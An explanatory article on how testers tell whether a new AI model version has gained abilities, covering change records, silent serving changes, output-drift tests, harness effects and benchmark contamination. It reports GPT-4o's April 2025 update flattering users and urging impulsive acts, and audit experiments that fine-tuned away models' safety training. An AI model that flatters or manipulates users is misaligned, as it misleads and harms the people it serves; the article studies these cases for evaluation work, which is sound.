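# Detecting new capabilities between versions of an AI model

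## What capability, emergence and model version mean

Detecting new capabilities between versions of an AI model means finding out whether a new version can do things that the one it replaces could not. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it. After further training they can answer questions and write software, and when a developer connects them to tools they can work through long tasks as agents. Developers replace these models several times a year. Users want to know what they gain from each new version, and developers and governments want to know early if it can, for example, break into computer systems.

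Usually, a capability seems new because the new version succeeds at a task and nobody can remember the old version doing anything similar. The new version may have gained an ability. But it's also possible that nobody gave the old version that task, or that somebody did and worded it badly. The new version may also have succeeded by luck, or the company may have changed the software around the model without changing the model.

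Testers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. It depends on the model and also on elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes to bring out the model's best performance, such as writing a clearer prompt, giving access to tools, allowing repeated attempts or adding a little extra training. In *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), the model Grok produced computer-aided designs of small working mechanisms, including a self-locking utility knife and a gravity timer. With one attempt at each of 46 tasks, Grok completed 19. In eight further independent runs, it completed between 15 and 18 tasks each time, and 24 different tasks across the eight. When each attempt could draw on the designs and test results of earlier attempts, the total rose to 36. Someone who saw only the 19 and the 36 might well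 think they came from two generations of the model, although both came from the same one.

### Capability and behaviour

A model's behaviour is what it does under ordinary prompts, and its capability is what it can do when it gets a fair chance and tries. If a model doesn't write a fraudulent email when asked, it may be refusing or it may be unable to, and rewording the request may show which.

Cognitive scientists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. It gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a reader can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. A base model, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to answer questions, may fail to reply in the required format but still give the right ending of the story a higher probability than the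 wrong one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other causes of failure, namely ambiguous wording, unstable text generation and scripts that misread the answer, so it treats a single failed item as only an observation.

A more exact definition comes from philosophy. According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back to G. E. Moore, "she can swim" means roughly that she would swim if she tried. Philosophers have applied this idea to AI models, saying that a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions (prompt, sampling settings, tools) under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Success must be reliable because a program that prints random words will eventually print a correct proof by luck. Because the definition requires only some set of conditions, failing on one bad prompt doesn't prove inability.

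In this definition, a model is "trying" to do a task only in the sense that aiming at the task best explains its output. A tester can check this by altering the question. Suppose a model answers that 16 days separate 3 March and 19 March. If the tester moves the first date to 4 March, the answer should change to 15. If the tester only writes the dates in another format, the answer should stay at 16. A model that has memorised the answer from its training data will probably fail the first check. The tester then discards outputs that were not attempts, such as refusals, rather than counting them as failures. The tester calculates the success rate of the remaining outputs, repeats the process under several sets of conditions, and takes the best result. If nearly all the outputs are discarded, the rest provide only weak evidence.

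The analysis has a known weakness. Suppose a developer has trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write a fraudulent email. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems strange to say that it can. Philosophers raised the same objection about people long ago, and the usual fix is to require that some way of succeeding also be available in practice. For comparing versions, this extreme case matters less than the common one in which training makes attempts rarer and so lowers a score without removing the ability.

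*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensity" to mean what a model tends to do, and criticises existing propensity tests for often confusing it with capability or refusal. The paper proposes a hill-shaped curve in which success is likely when the propensity lies within a band that suits the task, and less likely on either side. For example, one coding agent might be too cautious to run the command that would fix a bug, while another might be so bold that it deletes the file. If a developer moved either agent into the band, its score would rise, but it wouldn't be clear that the agent had gained any ability.

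Other definitions would classify some versions differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance, over many questions and many phrasings of the prompt, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A version that solves a class of puzzles under one unusual prompt but fails under forty ordinary ones has the ability according to the conditional analysis but lacks it according to the average. The paper does, however, distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which only training can supply. For comparing versions, the conditional analysis seems safer because it considers performance under the best conditions, whereas an average can rise merely because the new version is less sensitive to prompt wording.

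*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a matter of degree, based on the probability P(q) that a model solves task q within a fixed computing budget. The task counts as practically impossible for the model if P(q) is below some tiny bound ε, and as reliably solvable if P(q) is above a threshold δ. Between the two, results vary a great deal. For example, one version might solve a problem once in 200 tries and its successor 150 times in 200. If δ is one half, reliable solving is new in the successor. But if ε is one in a thousand, the problem was never practically impossible for the old version, so it is false to say that the old version could not solve it.

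Testers have to infer capability, because a test shows only how a model performs under the conditions somebody tried, and the definition also covers conditions that nobody has tried. One good set of conditions is enough to show that the new version can do a task. Showing that the old version could not is harder, because a tester has to rule out every set of conditions that might have worked, and no finite search does that completely.

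### What can change under one name

A model version is one fixed set of weights, offered or tested under a name. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Product names follow a looser practice, and under a single name a company can change any of these:

- the weights as a whole, by training a new model or continuing to train the old one
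- the post-training, a later and usually much smaller round of training that shapes how the model answers (this alters the weights too, so it makes a new version even if the name stays)
- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the company places before the user's first message
- the tools, such as web search or a place to run code
- the safeguards, which block some requests or send them elsewhere
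- the serving software, which sets things like how long the model reasons and how much of the conversation it keeps

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, so they are one version under two names. Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic also took snapshots during training and kept a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards, so "the model" in a test report could mean any of several sets of weights unless the tester specifies which.

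One model name can also cover two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how the earlier Claude Fable 5 automatically routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Someone who tests Fable 5 on a set of chemistry questions may therefore be grading answers from Opus 4.8.

An AI product's behavior can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In early 2026 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and related products. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had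 once sat idle. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, which lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation. Customers who used the same models directly through the API saw no change, and Anthropic's own evaluations at first did not reproduce the problem. When the company reversed the changes, Claude Code improved without a new model version.

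A model's outputs still vary somewhat even if the company changes nothing. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points to sampling settings that deliberately make outputs random and to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic.

Comparison is manageable if we attribute capabilities to the weights and treat everything else as a test condition. The drawback of this convention is that users may care more about what the product can do. If a filter blocked every dangerous answer, the product would lack an ability that the model inside it still had.

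### Senses of "emergent"

The most common word for new abilities is "emergent", which people use in at least four senses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. But a new version need not be larger than the old one, and the paper notes that better training data may let an ability appear in a smaller model. When comparing versions, it is therefore more useful to call an ability emergent if the weaker model lacks it and the stronger one has it.

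A second sense of emergence is abruptness. Wei and colleagues described a typical curve on which performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The rise may be more gradual than it looks, because the last model is about thirteen times the size of the one before it and three points can't show how steep the curve is in between. Researchers also dispute whether such jumps come from the models or from the way they are scored.

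People also call an ability emergent because nobody predicted it. For example, the Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance with a single worked example, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the architectural changes they had suggested. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. That is fair for extrapolating scores, but other evidence might have given a warning, so whether an ability counts as unpredicted depends on who was forecasting and what method they used.

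Finally, "emergent" can mean that nobody trained the model for the task. Krakauer and colleagues cite studies that use the word this way for analogical and legal reasoning. This sense is independent of the others, since a skill can appear suddenly even when a developer trained for it. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because companies rarely publish their full training data.

Krakauer and colleagues think all of this misses what the term means in complex-systems science. In that field, a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a short, higher-level description predicts its behaviour without the lower-level details, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without following molecules. The change need not be abrupt. They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation that comes with scale, a phase transition, compressed internal representations,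 a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over from one task to another. For a language model, they would want both success at the task and evidence of such structure inside the network. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt this standard and add that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against it.

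The stricter sense of "emergent" is probably the better use of the word, but it leaves out some new abilities. A new version could gain an ability by absorbing more facts, without any reorganisation, and the gain would matter just as much to anyone who had to guard against it. Havlík uses a broader sense, arguing that an ability spread across a whole network is already an emergent property of the system. On that view the old version's abilities are emergent too, so the word can't distinguish the new ones. It is simpler to call an ability "emergent" if the old version lacked it and the new one has it, and to state separately whether the change was abrupt or unforeseen.

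### Four claims

When someone reports that a new version has a new ability, the report may amount to any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The two versions differ.
2. The new version scores higher on some test, by more than chance would explain.
3. The new version can do something that the old one could not do even with the best elicitation.
4. The ability arrived abruptly, or nobody predicted it.

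A new version of a model may show no clear gain in capability. Suppose a developer makes a new version by training the old one further on business letters, which changes the weights. A tester then gives both versions the same 1,000 problems, each asking for the product of two four-digit numbers, with no calculator. The old version solves 400 and the new one 410. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the result is not good evidence that the new version is better at multiplication.

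Suppose the new version solves 700 multiplication problems, a score that luck can't explain. The old version also solves 700 when the tester asks it to write out the partial products before answering. The higher score is real, but the old version already had the ability. The new version just doesn't need the instruction.

Or suppose the old version never solves more than 5 of the 1,000 problems, whatever prompt the tester writes, however many attempts it gets, and even after a little extra training. This is good evidence that the ability is new, and the more thorough the search, the stronger the evidence. But the developer saved four copies of the weights during training, and these solve 120, 260, 410 and 560 problems. A month before release, its staff forecast a final score of about 690. The ability is new, but it developed gradually and as forecast.

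The example assumes that the tester first ran both versions under identical conditions, so that only the weights differed, and gave the old version any extra help only afterwards. Without that first run, a higher score may not even mean that the versions differ, as with Grok's scores of 19 and 36.

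## What a change record shows and what it cannot show

A tester can sometimes establish that two versions of a model differ without running either one, by reading the developer's published record of what changed. Change records are poor evidence of what a new version can do, although they are quick to read and people often use them for this purpose. Many also don't fully describe the changes.

### Kinds of record

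The most familiar record is a set of release notes, or changelog, where a developer lists changes by date. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, gives credit for a changelog only if a technical reader could understand from it what changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but these covered new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaved. Only two companies flagged the changes that affected safety. One person did all the scoring, so the exact counts might change slightly if someone repeated it.

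A model card or system card is a longer document published with a new model. It usually outlines the training and describes the tests and known weaknesses. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages and compares the model with earlier Opus models. According to the card, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. The released snapshot may therefore not have reached every score in the card.

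Developers also publish version identifiers, the names that a customer's software uses to request a model. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot. However, the GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", so a reader can't tell which dated snapshot produced them. Other identifiers are aliases, which a developer can point at a new model at any time. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

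A developer's internal training logs hold much more, such as the data and settings used and how the model's error fell during training, but developers rarely publish them. When a developer releases the weights, though, anyone can subtract one version's weights from the other's. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a little extra training (fine-tuning) moved the weights of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved them a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers, it took 256 steps to move them about as far, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Two updates of similar size can come from very different amounts of training, and the distance alone doesn't show how either one changed the model's abilities.

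### From a record to a capability

Suppose a release note reads, in full, "further trained on 50,000 solved programming problems". This describes what the developer did to the model, or claims to have done, whereas a capability is a property of the resulting model. Nobody has a rule for deriving a model's abilities from a description of its training, and even two runs of an identical training recipe can produce models with different abilities.

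The note is therefore compatible with almost any outcome. The new version may have learned a technique that the old one lacked. It may have gained nothing, because the old version could already solve such problems. It may also have got worse, for example because training on short solutions led it to skip its working. If the developer told the truth, the note establishes only that the versions differ, which is the first and weakest of the four claims about a new ability.

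A note that a new version had extra training on programming makes a gain in programming more likely than a gain in chess, which is a good reason to run a programming test. Model cards contain scores as well as descriptions. A score can support the claim that the new version does better on some test, but it is only as good as the test. A phrase like "improved reasoning", without a test result, is just the opinion of the company selling the model.

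### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the complete record of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still did not foresee what the update would do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small training adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. In this update, the adjustments were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

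Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem either. The standard evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it, and the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

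OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update and had not announced it prominently. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Fuller notes might not have helped much, though. A reader who learned that OpenAI had started rewarding thumbs-up ratings might have predicted flattery, or might have expected more helpful answers, as OpenAI did. Sycophancy is also a behaviour, which makes it easier to observe than an ability. If the people who trained the model couldn't predict its sycophancy from a full list of the changes, an outsider is unlikely to work out a new ability from a line or two of release notes.

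### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Testing both versions is the obvious remedy, but a poorly chosen test can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of ability. In 2023 OpenAI offered two snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June, and customers knew little about how they differed. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

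Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly all of them non-prime. In their view, neither version could test for primes, and only the default guess had changed. They had a similar complaint about the coding test, in which the June version lost marks for adding text around its code, whether or not the code was correct.

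Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure fits the criticism well, since that version called almost every number composite and half of them were. The March figure may not reflect real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with any factor below 30, which removes this shortcut and may be why they saw no skill.

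The results of the study's other mathematics test are harder to explain as guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lay in a short interval, it was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. But the average answer had shrunk from about 2,160 characters to 10. The March version followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, while the June version just gave a number. The instruction added 56.6 percentage points to the score in March and 3.2 in June.

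So the missing working probably accounts for most of the drop. A tester would have to look for a prompt that brought the working back to find out whether the June version had lost the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study contained no good evidence of a lost ability, but that doesn't show that the ability survived.

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on the revised prime test, from 49.6% with its March snapshot to 76.2% with its June snapshot. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had issued new snapshots of both models in June could not have told which would do better.

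### Different outputs from the same model

In August and early September 2025, some users got worse answers from Claude even though nobody had changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The share grew after Anthropic made a routine change on August 29 to how it spreads traffic between servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

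Another fault, which began on August 25, occasionally made a model output an unsuitable token (a word or piece of a word), such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. The last fault was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's program for a particular chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The public record also came late. By September 9, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog, Anthropic had stated that the decline had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between August 5 and September 4. On September 12, Anthropic added to *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

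If a tester had measured Sonnet 4 on August 31 and its successor in October, part of the apparent gain could have come from repaired servers. The size of the error would also have depended on where the tester bought access, because misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### Finding a change that nobody announced

Because a record may be late or missing, researchers have developed tests that look for changes in the model's outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether the same process could have produced two sets of answers. One set comes from a reference copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service today.

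The test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. Let *a* be the average number of matches between two answers from the reference pile, *b* the average between two answers from today's pile, and *c* the average between one answer from each. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the test calculates

*a* + *b* − 2*c*

If the two piles come from the same model, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 30 and *c* is 22, the result is 16. To judge whether 16 is large, the tester can combine the piles, split them at random many times and repeat the calculation for each split. If the random splits almost never give 16 or more, the service's answers probably have a different distribution from the reference's.

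In simulations, Gao and colleagues used about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The test caught altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. They also checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

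A positive result contains very little information about abilities. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, and the test detected the change from the way the model continued passages of Wikipedia. A tester would have learned that the model had changed, but not that the change concerned programming. The size of the difference between outputs is also a weak guide to abilities. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two sets of outputs was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.392, so one accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other). For example, if two models fail nearly every problem, one with incorrect code and the other with gibberish, their outputs are far apart but their scores are almost the same.

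*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for changes in one behaviour at a time. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance on how toxic it is, and the test checks whether the ratings have shifted between versions. It tracks an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, on each new batch of prompts, that the two versions will get different ratings. A small neural network chooses the bets based on what it learned from earlier batches. If nothing has changed, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A tester who announces a change only at 20 units therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often she checks. With an ordinary statistical test, checking after every batch would raise that rate. The tester can also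 set a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

To try this out, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned away the safety training of three models and saved ten checkpoints of each. With Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for the others. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

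Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing capabilities. They tested Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, on translation from English into Spanish and French. They set the tolerance equal to the shift caused by adding worked examples to Llama's prompt, so that an effect of prompting alone would not trigger the test. The test reported a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Aya's average score for overlap with a reference translation was 0.297, against 0.168 for Llama. Much of this gap may well be a difference in ability, but Llama sometimes misread the instruction or added unnecessary English text, which could lower its score on sentences it was able to translate. The test doesn't indicate which model is better, because it measures only how far apart the scores are. It also requires a program to score the behaviour, so it can't detect changes that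 the program doesn't score.

Chauvin and colleagues test whether a model has changed by sending the service the single letter "x" and looking at the probabilities it returns for the first token of the reply. These vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices they used, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about some earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

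Most services don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead searches for prompts where the most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, so that a tiny change to the model visibly changes its answers. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids detectable patterns in its queries. These methods make it harder to hide a change, but they don't show what the change did. A model's reply to the letter "x" doesn't show whether it can prove a theorem, and Chauvin and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

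### What a record is good for

Testing is expensive, and a change record helps evaluators decide which tests to rerun. If a developer reports more training on programming, they can start with the coding and cybersecurity tests. If it reports a new safety filter, they can start with refusals. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that tie a developer's obligations to the kind of change. A developer would have to re-evaluate a model fully after a large shift in measured capability, update its documentation after a drift in outputs, and publish a log entry after changing a component such as the system prompt or a filter. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they concede that a developer could keep its scores steady on the reference tests while the model changed in ways those tests don't measure.

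Records can also rule out explanations of a measured gain. Suppose a new version scores 20 points higher on a mathematics benchmark. If its training data ended before anyone published the questions, it can't have memorised the answers. If the logs show that both versions were trained with the same amount of computing power, extra computing power didn't cause the gain. The strongest record is one that proves the model did not change. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. If two tests used the same hash but got different scores, the difference must have come from something other than the model, such as the prompt, the sampling settings or chance.

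This kind of reasoning works only if the record is complete. Anthropic's traffic change of August 29 looked so ordinary that the company did not at first connect it with the complaints that followed. A tester who ruled out server faults that week because Anthropic had reported none would have been wrong.

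## Giving both versions the same test

To find out whether a new version can do more than the old one, a tester has to run both on the same tasks under the same conditions. If only the weights differ, a gap in scores that is too large to be due to chance must come from the weights. But testers often run the two versions months apart, and in the meantime they improve their software, correct their questions or raise their spending limits.

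### What to hold fixed

The table lists the main conditions. One is the harness, the software around the model in a test. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier conversation remains in the model's input. Some examples in the last column involve a condition that is the same for both versions but suits only the old one.

| Condition | How it can imitate a gain | How it can hide a gain |
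|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The new version gets an easier set, or a corrected one on which every model scores higher | So many tasks are faulty that neither version can score any higher |
| Prompt | The developer has polished the prompt for the new version only | The tester reuses a prompt written for the old version, and the new one misreads it |
| Harness | Only the new version keeps its earlier reasoning from step to step | The harness deletes reasoning that the new version relies on more than the old one did |
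| Tools | Only the new version can run code | The tools come in a format that only the old version knows well |
| Token and time budget | The new version has ten times as many tokens | The new version works for longer and runs out, while the old one never reached the limit |
| Sampling settings | The new version gets several attempts and the tester counts the best | The new version runs at a lower reasoning effort |
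| Grader | A more lenient script marks the new version's answers | The script rejects correct answers in a format that only the new version uses |
| Safeguards | A filter blocked some of the old version's answers, and the company has since relaxed it | A stricter filter blocks the new version, or passes its tasks to a weaker model |
| Internet access | Only the new version can look up the solutions | Only the old version could look them up |

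Careful testers also run into these problems. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out more and more often. It then reran only some recent, high-scoring models. The other models' published scores still came from the smaller budget, so anyone comparing one of them with its successor could mistake the effect of the extra tokens for greater ability.

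Unreliable connections can have a similar effect. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the hardest tier in July 2025, service errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, which Epoch's procedure generally counted as incorrect. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved the eight interrupted problems. That is unlikely, but a successor with a better connection could easily have gained a few points without being any better at mathematics.

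Safeguards have become harder to hold constant. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, whose filters can refuse a question or pass it to Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% (94th place) when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as failures even if Fable 5 could have answered them.

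Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates out the tasks that Fable 5 carried out entirely by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This is a fairer comparison, but it leaves out the blocked tasks, about 35% of the total. The filters are meant for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where people most want to know about new abilities.

### One harness or the best harness

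The largest effects come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same games.

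Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a shorter version. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000 and the best Standard run about $26,000, so the adapter's higher score didn't come from more spending.

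The harness also changed how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though oddly it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, higher than at low effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Someone who had used only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play these games well.

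OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an explanation based on its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this explanation.

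When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain of about 55 points is still very large, but the popular comparison made it look like 92. Scores under the developer's preferred settings can't be compared as cleanly, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from ARC Prize's semi-private ones.

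A tester can use one harness for both versions or give each the harness that suits it best, depending on what she wants to know. A single harness is better for finding out whether the change in weights caused the difference in scores, and ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for comparing models on equal terms. But a shared harness can still favour one version. If a developer trains its new version to rely on stored reasoning, a harness that deletes the reasoning handicaps the new version more than the old.

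Giving each version its best harness comes closer to measuring capability, because each model gets a fair chance to show what it can do. It also tells customers more about what they will get. This approach makes sense when the tester is worried about a dangerous ability, since a poorly designed harness could hide it. But people rarely put equal effort into both versions. A developer may spend weeks adjusting the harness for a model it is about to sell and no time on the harness for the model it is about to replace.

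Running both versions under both harnesses is best if there is enough money. Suppose the old version scores 30% with the old harness and 50% with the new one, while the new version scores 45% and 70%. A company that published only the 30 and the 70 would report a gain of 40 points. The four scores show that the new weights add 15 to 20 points and the new harness adds the rest. If the new version had scored higher under one harness and lower under the other, the tester would have to name the harness when saying which version was better.

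### Leaked questions

Even under identical conditions, a new version may score higher because its training data included test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. This especially affects comparisons between versions, because the newer one usually has more recent training data. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more copies and discussions of it there are to learn from, so scores can rise from version to version even if ability doesn't.

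SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, the model has to fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check its code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt each model for up to 15 turns, varying the wording to see what it would reproduce. All three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

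Memory of this kind raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. According to the model's written reasoning, the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, so the model seems to have remembered the project's release notes. A better programmer who hadn't seen those notes might have failed the task.

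Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work showing that paraphrased questions escape a search for matching text, and that questions can also leak through datasets derived from a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* also explains that, even without leaked text, a developer who repeatedly checks new checkpoints against the same private test and keeps whichever does best gradually selects models that happen to suit that test.

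*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search. The developers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with a similar meaning. However, the search covered only the tasks they added themselves, and an outsider can't repeat it without the training data.

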